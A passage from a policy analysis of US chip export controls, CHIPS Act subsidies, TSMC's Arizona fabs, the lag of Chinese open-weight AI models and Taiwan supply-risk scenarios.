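The main argument against the equipment controls is that they hurt the companies they are supposed to protect. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that they have led Chinese chipmakers to "design out" American tools in favor of Chinese and third-country ones. American toolmakers then lose revenue in the world's largest equipment market, which leaves them less money for research. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* raised the related concern that restricting tools could slow the advance of chip technology worldwide.

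Another CSIS paper, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, counters that China set out to end its dependence on foreign equipment long before the United States expanded its controls. This is a good argument against the claim that the controls created the policy, but a weaker one against the claim that they sped it up. A government can want domestic tools for years while its chipmakers keep buying better foreign ones, and the controls gave China's chipmakers a reason to stop.

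The evidence on revenue poses a problem for both sides. China was still buying huge amounts of foreign equipment in 2024, so the controls had not yet closed the market to toolmakers, partly because of their many gaps. Closing those gaps would hold China back more, but it would also cost the toolmakers more revenue. The commission had foreseen this and suggested in a footnote that new plants in the United States would give toolmakers other customers. Under that approach, the export controls depend on the success of the subsidies. The objection has little support so far, at least on lithography, since Chinese chipmakers have found no domestic replacement for ASML's best machines.

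### Three generations in chips, three months in models

A lead in hardware does not seem to give a proportionate lead in AI. SMIC reached 7 nanometers about five years after TSMC and is still in that class. But Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the best Chinese open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, about three months behind the best public closed models.

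Raschka takes an open model's score on a common index and finds the first date on which a public closed model reached it. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grew only because time passed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a similar lag, a little over four months, based on the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. The real gap could be wider, because the laboratories may have stronger unreleased models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring every period with one set of benchmarks, but also find that the best open models can do many of the same coding and agent tasks as closed ones.

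Chinese developers have not had to rely on Chinese chips, so the small gap does not show that chips are unimportant. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which, like the A800, had a reduced connection speed to satisfy the 2022 rules. Its R1 model, built on V3, was 130 days behind at release by Raschka's count. Chinese companies could also use chips bought before the controls or rent computing abroad, a route that CNAS listed as unresolved in October 2023. Work's argument that hardware gives the United States a lead in AI would be tested more fairly if Chinese developers had to train only on chips made by SMIC.

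Good chips alone, though, are not enough to keep a developer close to the frontier. Amazon faces no export controls, but its Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi. This single case is only suggestive, because Amazon may have been aiming for low cost more than the highest score. It fits Schmidt's view in 2020 that algorithms are hard to keep from a rival.

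The American advantage may be larger in how much AI each country can run. A developer trains a model once but needs computing power every time someone uses it. The American Enterprise Institute argues that Chinese laboratories lack the chips to serve users around the world. Benchmark scores do not measure that shortage, so a country could trail by only three months on Raschka's index and still be unable to supply its best model to everyone who wants it.

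## Chip manufacturing in the United States and dependence on Taiwan, 2021 to 2026

The commission wanted to slow China and to have several sources of cutting-edge chips in the United States. By December 2026, the country had partly met the second goal. TSMC was mass-producing advanced chips in Arizona, using a process two generations behind its best. Intel had started using a newer process nearby, and Samsung's new plant in Texas was years behind schedule.

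### The CHIPS Act and its tax credit

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, mostly grants, and a tax credit for chip plants and their equipment. The commission had asked for a credit of 40 percent. Congress set it at 25 percent and raised it to 35 percent in the 2025 budget law, according to the tax software company Instead (2026). For a $30 billion plant that qualified in full, the credit would be worth $7.5 billion at the original rate, $10.5 billion at the current rate and $12 billion at the rate the commission wanted. The original rate matched the bottom of the 25 to 30 percent range that the commission attributed to rival countries, and the current rate exceeds the top.

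Chipmakers can receive federal grants in addition to the 35 percent tax credit. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that runs the grant program, awarded TSMC $6.6 billion for three Arizona fabs, about a tenth of the $65 billion they were then expected to cost. A plant that receives the credit and a grant covering a tenth of its cost gets more federal help than the commission proposed.

The credit will not apply to property whose construction begins after December 31, 2026, unless Congress changes the current statute, which is reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 26, §48D*. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on December 4, four weeks before the deadline, though the timing may be a coincidence. Wessner (2026), in *Computing Power and Competition*, testimony to a House subcommittee in April, urged Congress to keep the credit and consider expanding it.

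### What the American plants make

TSMC's first Arizona fab has been mass-producing chips since late 2024 using N4, an improved version of the company's 5-nanometer process. It is making more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). That figure includes small chips for watches as well as phone processors, and it does not show how many chips Apple needs in total. The City of Phoenix describes the plant's yields as comparable to those in Taiwan.

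Builders finished the structure of TSMC's second Arizona fab in 2025, but the company does not expect volume production of 3-nanometer chips there until the second half of 2027. The previous target was 2028, and TSMC brought it forward at the urging of American customers, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). The third fab should make 2-nanometer chips by the end of the decade. In July 2026, TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, for a total of $265 billion. President Trump gave the figure as $365 billion at the December groundbreaking, and the company corrected it.

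Intel is important to the commission's goal because it is the only American company that can make leading-edge logic chips. *How Intel's Innovation Problem Became a National Security Crisis*, an essay in the journal *American Affairs*, ranks it last of the world's three leading-edge manufacturers in 2024, when it was buying about 30 percent of its wafers from outside suppliers such as TSMC. In August 2025 the federal government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded but not yet paid. That October, Intel announced that its 18A process, which it places in the 2-nanometer class, was in production in Arizona, starting with its own laptop processors. This is an advance, but it does not show that Intel could make the large AI processors that Nvidia and others order from TSMC.

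Samsung has made older chips in Austin for many years. In 2021 it announced an advanced plant in nearby Taylor, to open in 2024. It later delayed the opening to 2026 while it looked for customers, and in July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract.

Intel is the only company that arguably makes state-of-the-art chips in the United States, and it makes them mainly for itself. If TSMC and Samsung keep to their plans, the several domestic sources the commission called for could exist by about 2030.

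Even then, wafers for AI processors would need advanced packaging. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, told a forum covered by the Taipei Times in June 2026 that TSMC made its first wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors in Arizona in October 2025 but had to send them to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant only this year. Intel has had an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico since 2024, so the United States has some capacity, though customers would have to adapt their designs to use it.

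### The case against subsidy

Some of the best objections to this program came before Congress funded it. In July 2021 Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, testified at a hearing published as the House Intelligence Committee's *Microelectronics* (2021). She called the idea of trusted domestic foundries naive and dangerous, because a plant's location does not guarantee that nobody has tampered with its chips. She wanted measurable security standards for all chips, wherever they were made. She also argued that the government was badly suited to choosing which companies to back, and that subsidies for particular companies would weaken the competition that punishes poor performance.

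The point about tampering is sound, but it does not address the commission's main worry, that shipments might stop. Porter agreed that relying on one location for most of the world's foundry chips was not resilient. She asked whether customers would move their orders to a copy of TSMC in the United States and, if not, what else they would need.

David Isaacs of the Semiconductor Industry Association replied that the industry was not seeking self-sufficiency. It wanted to narrow the cost difference enough that buyers such as Apple and Amazon would want some of their supply made elsewhere (Thomas, 2021, *House Hearing Airs Cases For and Against Semiconductor Funding Surge*). Will Hunt, an analyst at Georgetown University, defended the subsidies as protection against a disruption in Taiwan or South Korea. He considered them only a first step and also wanted more research funding and more visas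 for skilled workers.

Isaacs has been more accurate than Porter about customers. Apple is buying from Arizona on a large scale, Nvidia has had wafers made there, and AMD plans to use the local 2-nanometer line for its sixth-generation EPYC server processors, which are already on sale. TSMC's managers once estimated that running a leading-edge fab in the United States cost about 50 percent more, but *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the first fab was contributing to profits by July 2026. TSMC forecast in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that its new overseas fabs would take 2 to 3 percentage points off its gross margin at first and 3 to 4 later, which it can afford with a margin of 67.7 percent.

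It is harder to tell how much of this investment the subsidies caused. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, two years before the Act, although Isaacs said the prospect of funding was part of the reason. The later expansions came during an AI boom and under the threat of tariffs. The $6.6 billion grant is 2.5 percent of the $265 billion TSMC now plans to spend, but the tax credit could be far larger. If $150 billion of that spending qualified at 35 percent, TSMC would receive $52.5 billion, more than all the manufacturing incentives in the Act.

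Porter was right about two other things. She warned that "foundries have no value without a skilled workforce," and TSMC then delayed its first Arizona fab because it could not find enough people to install the equipment, as Fortune (2024) reported. Her warning about picking winners also describes Intel's case rather well. The government began by offering grants to several competitors and later became a major shareholder in the weakest of the three leading-edge companies. There is a security argument for keeping Intel in business however it performs, but Porter expected arguments of this kind to weaken market discipline.

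### The 2026 agreement and Taiwan's two-generation rule

The Trump administration has relied more on tariffs. Under an agreement of January 15, 2026, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan's government is to provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*. The two sums should not be added as if both were cash, because Taiwan's government would have to repay lenders under the guarantees only if borrowers defaulted.

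The agreement also ties future chip tariffs to construction. A Taiwanese company building a US plant may import 2.5 times the planned capacity free of national security duties while it builds, and 1.5 times the new capacity once it finishes. For a plant with a planned capacity of 20,000 wafers a month, the allowance would be 50,000 wafers a month during construction and 30,000 afterwards. Since the allowance shrinks once the plant is finished, a company that depends on it has a reason to start building another.

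Tariffs could also weaken the lead in AI that domestic plants are supposed to protect. CNAS's *Semiconductor Imports and U.S. National Security* (2025) warned that higher chip prices could slow the construction of American data centers and make the country less attractive for training models. The quotas reduce that risk for companies that build in the United States, but buyers still pay more for imports above the quotas.

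Taiwanese officials said in late 2025 that they would keep overseas fabs two generations behind those at home, a policy known as N-2. They had earlier described a gap of one generation. TSMC's announced schedule fits the two-generation rule only some of the time, if N4 counts as part of the 5-nanometer generation and A16 as part of the 2-nanometer generation.

| Date | Newest volume process in Arizona | Newest in Taiwan | Gap |
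|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | N4 | 3 nm | 1 generation |
| End of 2026 | N4 | 2 nm | 2 generations |
| End of 2027, planned | 3 nm | 2 nm | 1 generation |
| End of 2028, planned | 3 nm | A14 | 2 generations |
| About 2030, planned | 2 nm and A16 | A14 or later | At least 1 generation |

If Taiwan counts A16 as a separate generation, the 2027 gap becomes two generations and the plan complies with the policy. Officials therefore have considerable discretion in applying the policy. Even without it, TSMC has commercial reasons to start new processes near its engineers in Taiwan.

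A plant one or two generations behind can still serve as Work's hedge against being cut off, because it provides advanced chips. Blackwell, for instance, uses a 4-nanometer-class process. But such a plant is a poor way to preserve a technological lead. TSMC develops new processes in Taiwan and copies them abroad, so without Taiwan the Arizona fabs might go on making the same chips for years. The company plans a research center in Arizona, which could eventually reduce that problem.

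### What the United States could make without Taiwan

Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the advanced logic chips that AI requires, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). The US share of all wafer fabrication had fallen below 10 percent by 2024, so the CHIPS Act had not visibly reversed the decline in its first two years.

TSMC does not publish Arizona's output, so it can only be estimated roughly. The company's 2020 plan gave the first fab a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month. If the plant now processes 20,000 to 30,000 a month and each wafer sells for about $18,000, it would bring in $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion a quarter. In the second quarter of 2026 TSMC's revenue was $40.2 billion, and processes of 5 nanometers and below provided 66 percent of its wafer revenue, which implies at most $26.5 billion from those processes. On these assumptions Arizona accounts for some 4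 to 6 percent of TSMC's leading-edge business. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that TSMC's plants were running at 96.6 percent of capacity. The company therefore could not make up a loss in Taiwan by raising output at its other fabs.

The position for AI processors alone is better than that percentage suggests. A Blackwell processor contains two very large dies, and a wafer holds about 60 such dies. If 60 percent of the dies worked, each wafer would yield 18 processors, and a fab running 20,000 wafers a month could supply more than 4 million processors a year. But the fab would have to stop making chips for Apple and all its other customers, and the processors would also need memory from South Korea and far more advanced-packaging capacity than the United States has. In the first year of a crisis, packaging would probably limit the supply of AI processors more than wafers would.

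The Trump administration wants domestic plants to meet 40 percent of US demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term in January 2029. Taiwan has called moving 40 percent of its chip capacity to the United States "impossible." That is a different measure, since US demand is only part of what Taiwan supplies. But the administration's goal also looks out of reach, because only two of TSMC's US fabs are due to be in volume production by January 2029. TSMC's plan is slower. Its Arizona site, once complete, should have about 30 percent of the company's capacity for 2-nanometer and more advanced chips, according to the market research firm TrendForce.

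### Blockade, destruction and capture

A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would leave the island's fabs intact but might soon halt production. The Hoover Institution's *Conclusion and Discussion of Recommendations*, the closing chapter of its 2023 study, put Taiwan's stocks at about ten days of natural gas and forty days of coal, and Taiwan has since shut its last nuclear reactor. Chip plants also need a steady supply of imported gases, chemicals and spare parts. China would lose what it buys from Taiwan too, including American-designed AI chips that TSMC makes there. If the blockade ended within weeks, the plants could probably recover. A fab in the United States is most useful in this scenario, because it keeps some production going while governments negotiate.

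The destruction of TSMC's plants in Taiwan would be much worse for everyone, and its effects would last for years. TSMC took more than four years to get from announcing its first Arizona fab to volume production, and it had intact plants in Taiwan to copy. Yet the United States would not fall behind China in technology. The N4 process used in Arizona is a generation ahead of China's 7-nanometer-class process, Intel's 18A is further ahead, and Samsung would still have its plants in South Korea if the war did not reach them. But the American advantage in the number of chips could shrink sharply, since SMIC's plants on the mainland might keep working.

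The reversal Work described could happen only if China captured TSMC's 2-nanometer plants and ran them. China would then be two generations ahead of the N4 process used in Arizona, which happens to match Work's figure. It would be roughly level with Intel's 18A, if Intel's classification of that process is accurate. Five years ago, no American company had a process that would have kept the United States level with China after such a capture.

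But China would have to capture the plants in usable condition. EUV machines come only from ASML, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable those in Taiwan. The Hoover study notes, in its discussion of China, that even older lithography machines need Dutch, Japanese and American specialists to keep them running. The fabs would also need Taiwanese engineers willing to work for an occupier, and foreign parts and materials that the United States and its allies would surely cut off. China might finish some chips already in production, and perhaps make a few more by stripping some machines to repair others, but sustained production at 2 nanometers seems unlikely.

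The longer-term gain might be larger. Chinese engineers could take EUV machines apart, study TSMC's process records and recruit or coerce its staff, which would help China build its own equipment. Capture could therefore help China catch up sooner, but it probably would not put it two generations ahead soon after an invasion.

### Does moving fabs abroad weaken Taiwan's protection?

Many people in Taiwan see its chip plants as a "silicon shield." In this view, China will hesitate to attack plants it needs, and the United States will defend Taiwan because it cannot do without them. Each fab in Arizona would then make Taiwan a little less safe. The Stimson Center reports that the Trump administration's forceful approach to reshoring has reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States.

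According to the Hoover study, chips do not weigh heavily in Beijing's decisions about using force, and closer business ties between Taiwan and the United States strengthen deterrence. The first claim is plausible because Chinese leaders want Taiwan for reasons much older than TSMC. Export controls have also reduced China's supply of advanced chips from Taiwan, so it would lose less by attacking.

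The study is less convincing about Washington. It proposes judging domestic resilience by whether access to Taiwan's chips would still be a significant factor in an American decision about war. If the policy succeeded and chips were no longer a significant factor, the United States would have one less reason to fight for Taiwan, which is what the critics fear. The study's editors think shared values and regional security should be reason enough, but a Taiwanese voter could reasonably want the extra reason as well.

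For now the loss of protection is mostly hypothetical. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, told the June forum that Taiwan's chip industry was developing better than ever and that anyone who thought it was being hollowed out had not visited lately. TSMC is building 13 leading-edge and packaging plants there over the next several years. If Arizona eventually has 30 percent of TSMC's most advanced capacity, most of the rest will be in Taiwan. The United States will still have a strong material interest in defending the island and will still be exposed to the loss that Work warned about.
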